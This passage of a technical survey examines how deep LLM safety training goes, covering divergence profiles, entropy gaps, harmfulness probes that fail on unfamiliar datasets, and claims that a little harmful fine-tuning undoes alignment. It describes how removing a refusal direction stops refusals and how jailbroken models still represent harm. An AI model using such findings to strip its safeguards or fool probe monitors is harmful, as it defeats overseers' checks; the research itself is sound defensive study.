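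Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model still favoured were mostly line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and other formatting, not harmful words. They took this as a sign that safety training had started a broad change in the predictions without finishing it, but a difference in formatting style would produce much the same pattern. The number of these tokens fell with position for harmless prompts (from about 30 to 25) as well as harmful ones (from about 45 to 35), so part of the decline may have nothing to do with safety. The words already written narrow down what comes next, so two models with different styles may agree more as a response goes on. The base model in this comparison was Llama 3.1 and the safety-trained one was Llama 3, so the version may also explain some of the difference.

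Length has a similar effect. The token the base model favoured most often was the end-of-text token. Suppose a base model stops with probability 1% at some late position, and a model trained to be brief stops there with probability 20%. If the relative probabilities of all other tokens are the same in both models, the divergence at that position is 0.62 bits. Divergence like this at many positions would resemble the effect of deep safety training.

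Young reaches a related conclusion mathematically. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the opening of a response can accidentally change later predictions. Young shows that such changes beyond the harm horizon are uncorrelated with harm, and recommends measuring the chance of a new refusal alongside the KL divergence. If late divergence is high but a new refusal is no more likely than in the base model, training has not deepened the model's safety alignment.

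Low divergence late in a response is also ambiguous. The base model might have behaved safely at that point anyway, or the objective might have placed the decision earlier, as in *ShallowDefend*. Low divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped representing the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a response, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reading the hidden state there. Harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart from this hidden state when the marker was inserted later in the response, though the hidden states of the generated tokens gave a much weaker signal.

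Comparing profiles for harmful and harmless prompts, and for models with and without safety training, would remove some of these confusions, but it would not reveal which feature of the prompt triggers the refusal. On harmful prompts containing the word "bomb", a model that refuses only because of that word can have the same profile as one that recognises harm. Training the first model to recover from harmful openings could make its profile deep, but it would still comply with harmful requests that avoid the word.

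### The entropy gap and alignment as divergence estimation

The entropy of the next token can also be computed exactly from the output probabilities, and it needs only one model. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) averaged this entropy over all the tokens of each response, using 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four safety-trained models. Harmful answers had higher average entropy than refusals in every model, by 0.365 to 0.684. The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful answers averaged 1.161 and refusals 0.477.

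The two groups still overlap. If both were normally distributed with equal spread, the reported effect sizes would mean that a randomly chosen harmful answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen refusal 66–76% of the time. Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as confidence about safety, but it could reflect the wording more than any judgement of harm. A model trained repeatedly on a few stock refusals will produce them with low entropy, as it would any memorised sentence.

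They then used low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning, without any safety labels. Llama-3.1-8B withstood an average of 99.1% of attempts across 20 attack methods, up from 84.3%. This shows the gap is useful when the model's most confident response is already a refusal. If a model's most confident response to an unfamiliar request is to comply, the same reward would strengthen compliance.

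Divergence can also describe the training data. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that common alignment losses in effect estimate how far the distribution of preferred responses lies from that of rejected ones. The losses use the same kind of formula as MINE, and the model being trained acts as the critic. The KTO loss estimates total variation, BCO estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), and KLDO, which the paper introduces, estimates KL itself. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

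These divergences compare good responses with bad ones, not a trained model with its base, so a large value would not indicate depth. In a dataset of stock apologies and detailed harmful answers, the total variation between the two is close to its maximum of 1, whether or not a model trained on that dataset would recognise an unfamiliar harmful request.

Haldar and colleagues also derive the prediction that estimating the divergence teaches a model, as a side effect, to classify prompts as safe or harmful, which pushes the hidden states for the two groups apart. Datasets that pair compliance with refusal produced a stronger separation than ordinary preference data. Across models trained with different methods, those with a larger separation also had fewer successful attacks against them. The token-by-token profiles have no similar comparison with attack success. However, this comparison uses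 distances between hidden states, and a model could also separate the groups by a surface cue.

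## Probes for harmfulness and their failure on new data

Researchers usually train a probe on labelled prompts and test it on others to see whether hidden states separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. These probes are often more than 98% accurate, but their accuracy can fall below 10% when the test prompts come from another dataset. Even a probe that stays accurate may read a feature that has no effect on whether the model refuses.

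### From a probe's loss to usable information

Mutual information measures everything that any decoder could extract, however complicated the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are no help to someone who cannot decrypt them.

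Usable information limits the decoder to a chosen family of probes, V, such as all linear classifiers that give a probability for each label. Its definition is

H_V(S|Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ q(s|z) that any probe in V can reach

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

where H_V(S) is the lowest average loss without access to Z. A probe that cannot see the hidden state does best by reporting the share of each label, so H_V(S) is normally just the label's entropy, H(S). To estimate usable information, a researcher subtracts the trained probe's average loss on held-out prompts from H(S).

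The probe's simplicity causes error in the Barber–Agakov bound, which uses the same subtraction, but it is part of the definition here. The remaining errors come from having too few prompts to train or test the probe.

Processing can raise usable information, although it can never raise mutual information. In the example of two scrambled facts, a linear probe that sees B and C extracts nothing about harm. If a later layer computes A from them, the same kind of probe extracts the full bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality because processing only makes existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decrypting a text. Usable information can therefore differ between a base model and its safety-trained version even when their mutual information with the label is identical.

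Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, split the total into a contribution from each example:

contribution = log₂ q(s|z) − log₂ q(s)

Here q(s|z) is the probability that the probe gives the correct label, and q(s) is the probability from the best guess without the hidden state. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and a probe is right 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence. Each correct answer contributes log₂(0.98/0.5), or 0.97 bits, and each error contributes log₂(0.02/0.5), or −4.64 bits. The average is

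0.98 × 0.97 − 0.02 × 4.64 = 0.86 bits

If the same probe is right only half the time on new prompts but still reports 98% confidence, the average becomes

0.5 × 0.97 − 0.5 × 4.64 = −1.8 bits

| Accuracy on new prompts | Bits with unchanged 98% confidence | Bits after correcting the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 75% | −0.43 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −1.84 | 0 |

Usable information cannot be negative, because the family includes a probe that ignores the hidden state. The −1.8 bits is the score of one specific probe, which does worse than a probe that reports 50% for every prompt. The score turns negative once accuracy falls below about 83%, so an overconfident probe can score below zero even if its answers carry some information.

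### What a probe's success proves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that a probe can be accurate because it learned the task, rather than because the hidden states encode the answer. They studied probes for grammar, such as those that label each word's part of speech. Their control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has to memorise the labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones but more selective.

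Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that measuring information calls for the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound. They are right about mutual information. But where every prompt has its own hidden state, the most powerful possible probe would extract the full bit about harm from any model, trained or untrained. Probe results can therefore distinguish models only if the probe is limited. Usable information makes that limit explicit, and Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to learn the labels.

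Control tasks also have a weakness, because a probe that reads hidden states well may score well on random labels too. Hidden states record which word is present, so the probe can learn arbitrary labels attached to words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

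Hewitt and Liang's design also needs changing for safety data, where most prompts appear only once. A random label on one prompt doesn't help predict the random label on another, so every probe would score about 50% on held-out controls. A useful control has to base its labels on a feature that many prompts share.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the probability that a probe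 scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

A safety test could use the dataset in place of position. A researcher would shuffle the harm labels within each dataset and retrain the probe. If the probe had learned only to recognise datasets, it would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### High accuracy on familiar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's hidden state at the last token. They trained it on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from one of two datasets, then tested it on three datasets it had not seen. The table gives the range of results across models.

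| Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Dolly, all harmless (%) | HarmBench, all harmful (%) | AdvBench, all harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100 | 79–88 | 11–31 | 12–43 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99 | 89–95 | 0–8 | 0–15 |

The paper summarises the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless instructions and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar requests as harmless.

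Each unfamiliar dataset has only one label, so a probe that always answered "harmless" would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. It is better to judge a probe on harmless and harmful data together. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions was right on 94.2% of Dolly and 7.5% of HarmBench. On an equal mixture it would be right 51% of the time, about as often as the failed probe in the worked example. The hidden states of the two groups may have become mixed, or the probe may still have scored most harmful requests higher than most harmless ones but had its threshold in the wrong place. Unlike accuracy, AUC can distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

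Further experiments tested what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier given only counts of words and short phrases scored 84–100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. These counts alone were therefore nearly enough to predict the labels, although a probe could still have used something else.

In a more direct test, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded these versions to remove the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the errors.

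Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged as harmful 40–80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless ways, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running program).

### When the dataset gives away the label

In *False Sense of Security*, every harmful training prompt came from one dataset and every harmless one from another, so a probe could get every answer right by recognising the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examined whether more varied training data would prevent this, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included ordinary instructions, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material the model processes.

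A linear probe for harmfulness on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC across the held-out predictions was 0.912. In the four main models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features, and 89% of the time using the raw hidden states. Some datasets were entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so the source often determined the label. Fomin merged two similar datasets for the hold-out tests, leaving 17, of which six were entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed. If the datasets were equal in size and each mixed one were half malicious, knowing the dataset alone would provide 0.64 bits of information about the label, out of a maximum of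 about 1.

To find out which features were shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out a dataset:

retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

A value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are present, while a value that is near zero or negative means its role depends on a particular dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important autoencoder features were shortcuts.

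Removing the features that identify datasets did not solve the problem, because they partly overlapped with features that were useful for detecting attacks. Class balancing, reweighting and adversarial training did not close the gap either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines conditional usable information as what a representation adds once another variable is known. This offers a cleaner test, because if the known variable is the dataset, recognising the dataset does not raise a probe's score. But if all the prompts in a dataset have the same label, knowing the dataset already determines the label, so the test requires datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

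When classes are very easy to separate, the measure can also become useless for comparing conditions. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues added alarming keywords to harmless instructions and fine-tuned safety-trained models to answer them helpfully. They wanted to know when this would also make the models comply with harmful requests.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 94% of the instructions with four keywords at the end and 91% of those with the same keywords scattered. After fine-tuning, it answered harmful AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase 5% of the time with the keywords at the end and 69% of the time with them scattered. According to the researchers, this is because a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place, but scattered words force a broader change in its refusals.

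Linear separability could not have predicted this difference. In the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, eight training examples and a single direction were enough to tell the altered instructions from the originals in every keyword condition. The measure was already at its maximum everywhere, so it could not distinguish the harmless change from the one that removed most of the model's refusals. Each condition had only one training run, but a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be chance.

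### Retraining on the new data

A probe may fail on new data because the hidden states lack a distinction that this kind of probe can read, or because the distinction lies in a different direction from the one the probe learned. To find out which, a researcher can keep the language model fixed, train a new probe of the same kind on part of the new data, and test it on the rest.

Suppose the old probe scores −1.8 bits on the new data. If a new probe trained on that data scores 0.86 bits, the hidden states already contained readable information about harmfulness, and the old probe did not transfer. If the new probe scores about zero, this family of probes cannot learn the distinction from the hidden states with the available examples.

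Fomin's results include a similar comparison for six datasets with official test sets. Accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset than when it had trained on none of that dataset. Because the model was the same in both cases, much of the failure on new datasets came from the probe.

However, the new probe can also learn a shortcut. In the trigger-word example, a probe retrained on the prompts where the relation is reversed would recover the full 0.71 bits by reversing its response to "bomb". This would show only that the hidden states record the word.

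Training one probe on equal amounts of the original and reversed prompts is a stricter test. The word then doesn't predict the label, so a successful probe must use something else. That could still be a cue the two sets share, so the final test should use prompts from a third source.

### Positive results from 2026

The strongest evidence that probes read more than surface cues comes from tests that compare them with text-only classifiers on prompts from new sources. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. On types of wording held out of training, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's.

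Tsatsos then applied the probes to 2,474 prompts from other sources. The probes' advantage over text shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The training data broke the link between alarming words and harm, but evidently didn't remove every such cue.

In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues found that probes had a larger advantage over a text classifier. They tested both on labels from an external source, without retraining either. Their probes for harmful requests had an AUC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The probes' scores were well below their near-perfect scores on familiar data but far better than chance, and the word classifier's low score means vocabulary alone does not explain them.

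They also trained probes to predict whether the model's response would be unsafe, using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They kept related requests together when splitting the data, so that no probe was tested on a variant of a request from its training data. The AUC was 0.983 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 0.889 and 0.938 for the three other models. Among harmful requests alone, it was 0.973 for Llama, so the probe did more than detect harmful prompts. Automated judges labelled the responses, and the probes could have learned the judges' errors too.

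Other favourable results show less about transfer. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained six-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. On one dataset, the probe beat several much larger guard models (models trained to screen prompts and responses). But they trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. They also conclude that safety information is linearly separable, but a six-layer probe cannot establish this.

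*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that linear probes detected risk in the action sequences of AI agents more reliably than guard models' own outputs did. In training, each class within each of six benchmarks had the same total weight. If every benchmark has both safe and unsafe sequences, knowing which benchmark a sequence came from then doesn't help predict its label. This is a sensible precaution, but balancing the classes was not enough to make probes transfer in Fomin's experiments.

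These results are compatible with the failures. The worst failures came from probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset and scored by accuracy at a fixed threshold. The better results came from probes whose training data had fewer superficial cues to the label, or were measured by AUC, which does not depend on where the threshold is set. A developer who uses a probe as a monitor still has to set a threshold, so a high AUC on new data does not guarantee an acceptable rate of false alarms.

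### Whether the information comes from safety training

A successful probe does not show that safety training taught the model to recognise harm, because the same probe might work on the base model. Tsatsos tested this with four base models and two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. A probe trained on the base model had almost the same AUC when applied unchanged to the successors. The difference was between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on the independent prompts.

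The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, directions based on labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a changed direction is not evidence that the model has learned anything about harm. The size of the rotation also did not predict the change in AUC.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports a similar result for safety training alone. Probes trained at every layer of the base Llama-3-8B and two safety-trained versions readily distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in all three models, although the models differed in how safely they responded. The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the probes could have been distinguishing the datasets. Either way, their success did not reflect what safety training had changed.

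Any claim about the effect of safety training should be based on the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version, measured with the same prompts and probe family. In these experiments that difference was small. Pre-training seems to produce most of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that probes can detect, and safety training mainly changes how the model uses it.

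### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Hidden states hold a great deal of information that plays no part in the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave vision-language models an image and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states could predict, with nearly perfect accuracy, the colours and materials of objects in the image that the question did not mention. A probe's success shows that the hidden states contain the information, but researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether it affects the response.

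Interventions suggest that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate. *HARC* (2026) describes how researchers find a direction for each by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They take the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the later tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Removing the refusal direction stops the model from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

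Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, examined prompts whose harmfulness did not match whether the model refused them. When the model accepted a harmful prompt, the hidden state at the end of the instruction was closer to those of refused harmful prompts, but at a later position it was closer to those of accepted harmless prompts. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1.

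Both directions can make a model refuse. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction that only triggers refusal wording should produce "No", while adding one that changes the model's assessment of harm should produce "Certainly". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

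This helps to explain some jailbreaks, in which the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. A harmfulness probe would succeed on those prompts even though the model's safety behaviour failed. It is also common for a probe to detect a harmful request that the model then handles safely. In one of Li, Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asked Llama for a graphic description of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests scored it 0.998, the probe for unsafe responses scored it 0.069, and the model refused. The first score would have misled a developer who treated it as a measure of unsafe behaviour.

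Measuring the effect of interventions is difficult too. Li, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of estimating how strongly internal features affect behaviour. In all four model families, the methods disagreed about which effects were largest, so evidence from only one method should carry limited weight.

### When hidden states reveal more than outputs

A probe is useful only if it adds something to the prompt and the model's visible behaviour. Research on the correctness of models' answers shows how much the baseline matters. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) took the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used it to score new answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, this method selected the right answer 72–81% of the time, compared with 29–40% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the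 highest probability per token.

The TruthfulQA result may be less impressive than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues note that probability is a poor guide on this test because confident answers are often wrong. The direction came from 50 labelled TruthfulQA questions, so it could also have captured the wording of the test's correct answers. A direction from 50 science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points in three small models, compared with a gain over probability of 10 to 32 points on science questions. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the science direction to choose among five of them was no better than taking the answer built from its most probable tokens.

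In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues compared probes on a model's own hidden states with a different baseline, probes on another model's hidden states. In standard tests, the two were about equally good at predicting whether the first model's answers were correct. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output improved error detection by only 0.002 to 0.06 in AUC.

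Hidden states have a clearer advantage in predicting the model's own decisions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, but helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model computes its own decision to refuse, so some hidden state must encode it, but the model need not represent whether an answer is correct.

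A text classifier can also assess whether a request is harmful, since that depends on the request, but whether a particular model will comply depends on that model's own computation. This is a reason to prefer probes trained on the model's behaviour, such as Li, Yang and colleagues' probe for unsafe responses, over the much more common probes for harmful prompts. A developer could instead generate the response and judge it, but they found that a single pass over the prompt took only about 1.2% as long.

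When two models both refuse everything in a test, their behaviour cannot distinguish them, but internal measurements might. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first trained on 1,000 harmful responses and then received the same safety training. Both had similar, near-zero attack success rates on HarmBench afterwards.

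The researchers translated hidden states from the models' responses into lists of the 20 words they most strongly indicated. An automated judge that did not know which model each word came from counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. Models with the harmful history generally had higher counts, especially in the middle and later layers. When both models in a pair were trained on the same new harmful examples, the one with the harmful history became unsafe faster. In one case, "phishing" appeared among a model's internal words while it refused a request. After training on 200 harmful examples, the model gave an unsafe answer to the same request, and that answer contained the word "phishing".

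The average difference was small. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter models, at about 0.1 words per list, or roughly one extra word in every nine lists. A model also has to represent phishing to recognise and refuse it, so the presence of the word is not a fault by itself. The experiment does establish that models with matched refusals can respond differently to later training. Whether the word count can predict those differences is less certain, because the pairs compared only two training histories, and the harmful training could have caused both the higher counts and the fragility.

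## Description length and the information stored in weights

Two models can support equally accurate probes even though one probe learned from a hundred labelled prompts and the other needed ten thousand. Description length measures that difference in bits, while a probe's accuracy and the usable information calculated from its loss leave it out. Researchers use related quantities to study how much information a model's weights gained in training, and how much of that information is a record of particular examples.

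### Sending labels in blocks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of q, a good code needs −log₂ q bits to send that label. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and sending its weights would also take bits.

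Prequential coding gets around this by having both of them train the probe. Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from the hidden states, which costs one bit per label if there are two equally likely labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to code the next one. Before each later block, they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

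description length = (labels in first block) × log₂ K + Σ −log₂ q(correct label)

where K is the number of possible labels. The sum runs over all later blocks, with q from the probe trained on the earlier ones.

Suppose a researcher has 1,600 prompts, half of them harmful, and uses probes to test two models. To keep the numbers simple, each probe's confidence equals its accuracy.

| Labels sent | Labels already seen | Model 1: accuracy | Model 1: bits | Model 2: accuracy | Model 2: bits |
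|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 200 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 75% | 162 |
| 400 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 90% | 188 |
| 800 | 800 | 95% | 229 | 95% | 229 |
| Total | | | 548 | | 776 |

Both probes end at 95% accuracy, but sending the labels takes 228 more bits with Model 2. If Bob had a 95% accurate probe from the start, sending all 1,600 labels would take 458 bits with either model. Voita and Titov interpret the excess, 90 bits for Model 1 and 318 for Model 2, as the bits needed to send the probe itself.

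Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo, an early language model, using real part-of-speech labels and Hewitt and Liang's random labels. In ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000. When they ranked two higher layers by accuracy, the order changed with the random seed, but ranking by description length always gave the same order.

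They also tried variational coding, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. This number is the KL divergence between the learned distribution over weights and a distribution fixed in advance. The two methods agreed in their experiments, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often much too long. A comparison between models must therefore use the same coding method for both, as well as the same probe, prompts and blocks.

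Description length can expose a probe that memorises arbitrary labels, but it can miss a shortcut, which is a real regularity in the data and often easy to learn. Model 1 could be the model from the trigger-word example, whose cue also gives 95% accuracy, while Model 2 could represent harm in a form that takes the probe longer to learn. Model 1 would then have the shorter description length despite using the shortcut.

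### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply description length to a whole task. They want to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that later training only brings it out. Their measure, task complexity, is

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ, given the model's weights

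The programs are Python scripts, and their length excludes standard software libraries. The researchers built them in three ways. Some programs contain a compressed prompt with instructions or worked examples. Others contain compressed training examples and, when run, fine-tune the model on them. The rest contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program attaches to the model. The model helps compress the text, so text it predicts well takes fewer bits.

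The tasks were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following instructions, none of which concerned safety. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. Before adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%.

The researchers also compared pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. Pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best score for following instructions. Pre-trained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes) for its best mathematics score. After post-training, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly helped, although the paper's conclusion gives a figure under one kilobyte. Post-training had included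 the training data for both tasks, and the researchers note that this could explain part of the drop in program length.

Every such figure is an upper bound, because finding a program that works shows only that the shortest one is no longer than that. Proving that nothing shorter works would mean ruling out every shorter program. No general procedure can do this, partly because no procedure can always determine whether a program will finish. A large drop between two upper bounds is therefore good evidence of a drop in complexity, but not proof, since the search might have missed a short program for the pre-trained model.

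The size of the change to the weights can be an even looser bound. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, yet the mathematics training set takes only 30 million. A program could reproduce the change by storing the data and repeating the training, so at most about a hundredth of those 3 billion bits would be new information.

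### Whether few bits means shallow

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length below which to call an adaptation superficial, so they report the whole curve of length against score. For safety, the length would also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the score. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, starting a base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" prevented nearly all harmful output. That text is 25 characters, or 200 bits before compression, plus a little code to insert it. But a program that inserts it every time would make the model refuse harmless requests too, so the program would have to be longer if the score also rewarded helpful answers.

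A short program can still affect the whole response. Young's remedy for shallow training affects late positions, but beyond the harm horizon it only adds a single number to the log-odds of refusing. Length is also a poor guide to overfitting. A one-sentence instruction to refuse requests that would help someone hurt others takes few bits, and it could cover unfamiliar requests because it draws on what the model already knows about harm. A list of 10,000 forbidden requests takes far more bits and could fail if someone rewords one.

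The researchers suggest a different use in safety, judging whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. They would take the task's complexity without the model and subtract its complexity with the model. They acknowledge that the complexity without the model is very hard to estimate, because it requires a short program that does the task with no pre-trained model.

### Elasticity

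A compression argument may also explain why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. The model's loss on a text is the number of bits an ideal code based on its predictions would need, so lowering the loss is the same as improving compression. A model of limited size can't fit everything, and it lowers its total loss most by fitting the huge pre-training dataset well, even if it then fits the small alignment dataset less well.

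Their theorem describes what happens when someone adds a third and even smaller dataset, such as a few harmful examples. The model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pre-training data, by a factor proportional to

k = (size of pre-training data) / (size of alignment data)

Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pre-training dataset were 1,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data would change roughly 1,000 times faster.

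The factor k depends on modelling assumptions. The theory assumes a vocabulary of two tokens and a model that learns the probabilities of responses perfectly up to a certain length. It treats the model as if it were trained on all three datasets together, although developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues name their choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation.

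Compression alone does not explain why the theory predicts a much faster change for the alignment data. Suppose an ideal compressor handles three datasets that have no responses in common. Adding the third reduces the other two datasets' shares of the total by the same proportion, so every response in either of them needs the same number of extra bits. The faster change must come from the theory's other assumptions.

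Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment, one of which tested for resistance. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three copies of each model during training. They then trained earlier copies on responses from later ones (forwards) and later copies on responses from earlier ones (backwards). Training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on general instructions, for example, it was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. On safety data, the differences ranged from 0.0007 to 0.043. However, the two directions used different responses as targets. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, any model would have a lower loss on it.

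To test for rebound, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster before the decline slowed, and ended up lower. The scores of larger models, and of models with more pre-training, also fell faster at first.

These results don't depend on the theory, but they don't clearly support it. In the spring comparison, a larger alignment dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, so safety training on 10,000 examples should hold up better than training on 1,000. The rebound experiment found the opposite. It measured safety scores rather than compression, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the theory. But the experiments are stronger evidence that safety training is fragile than that elasticity makes it fragile.

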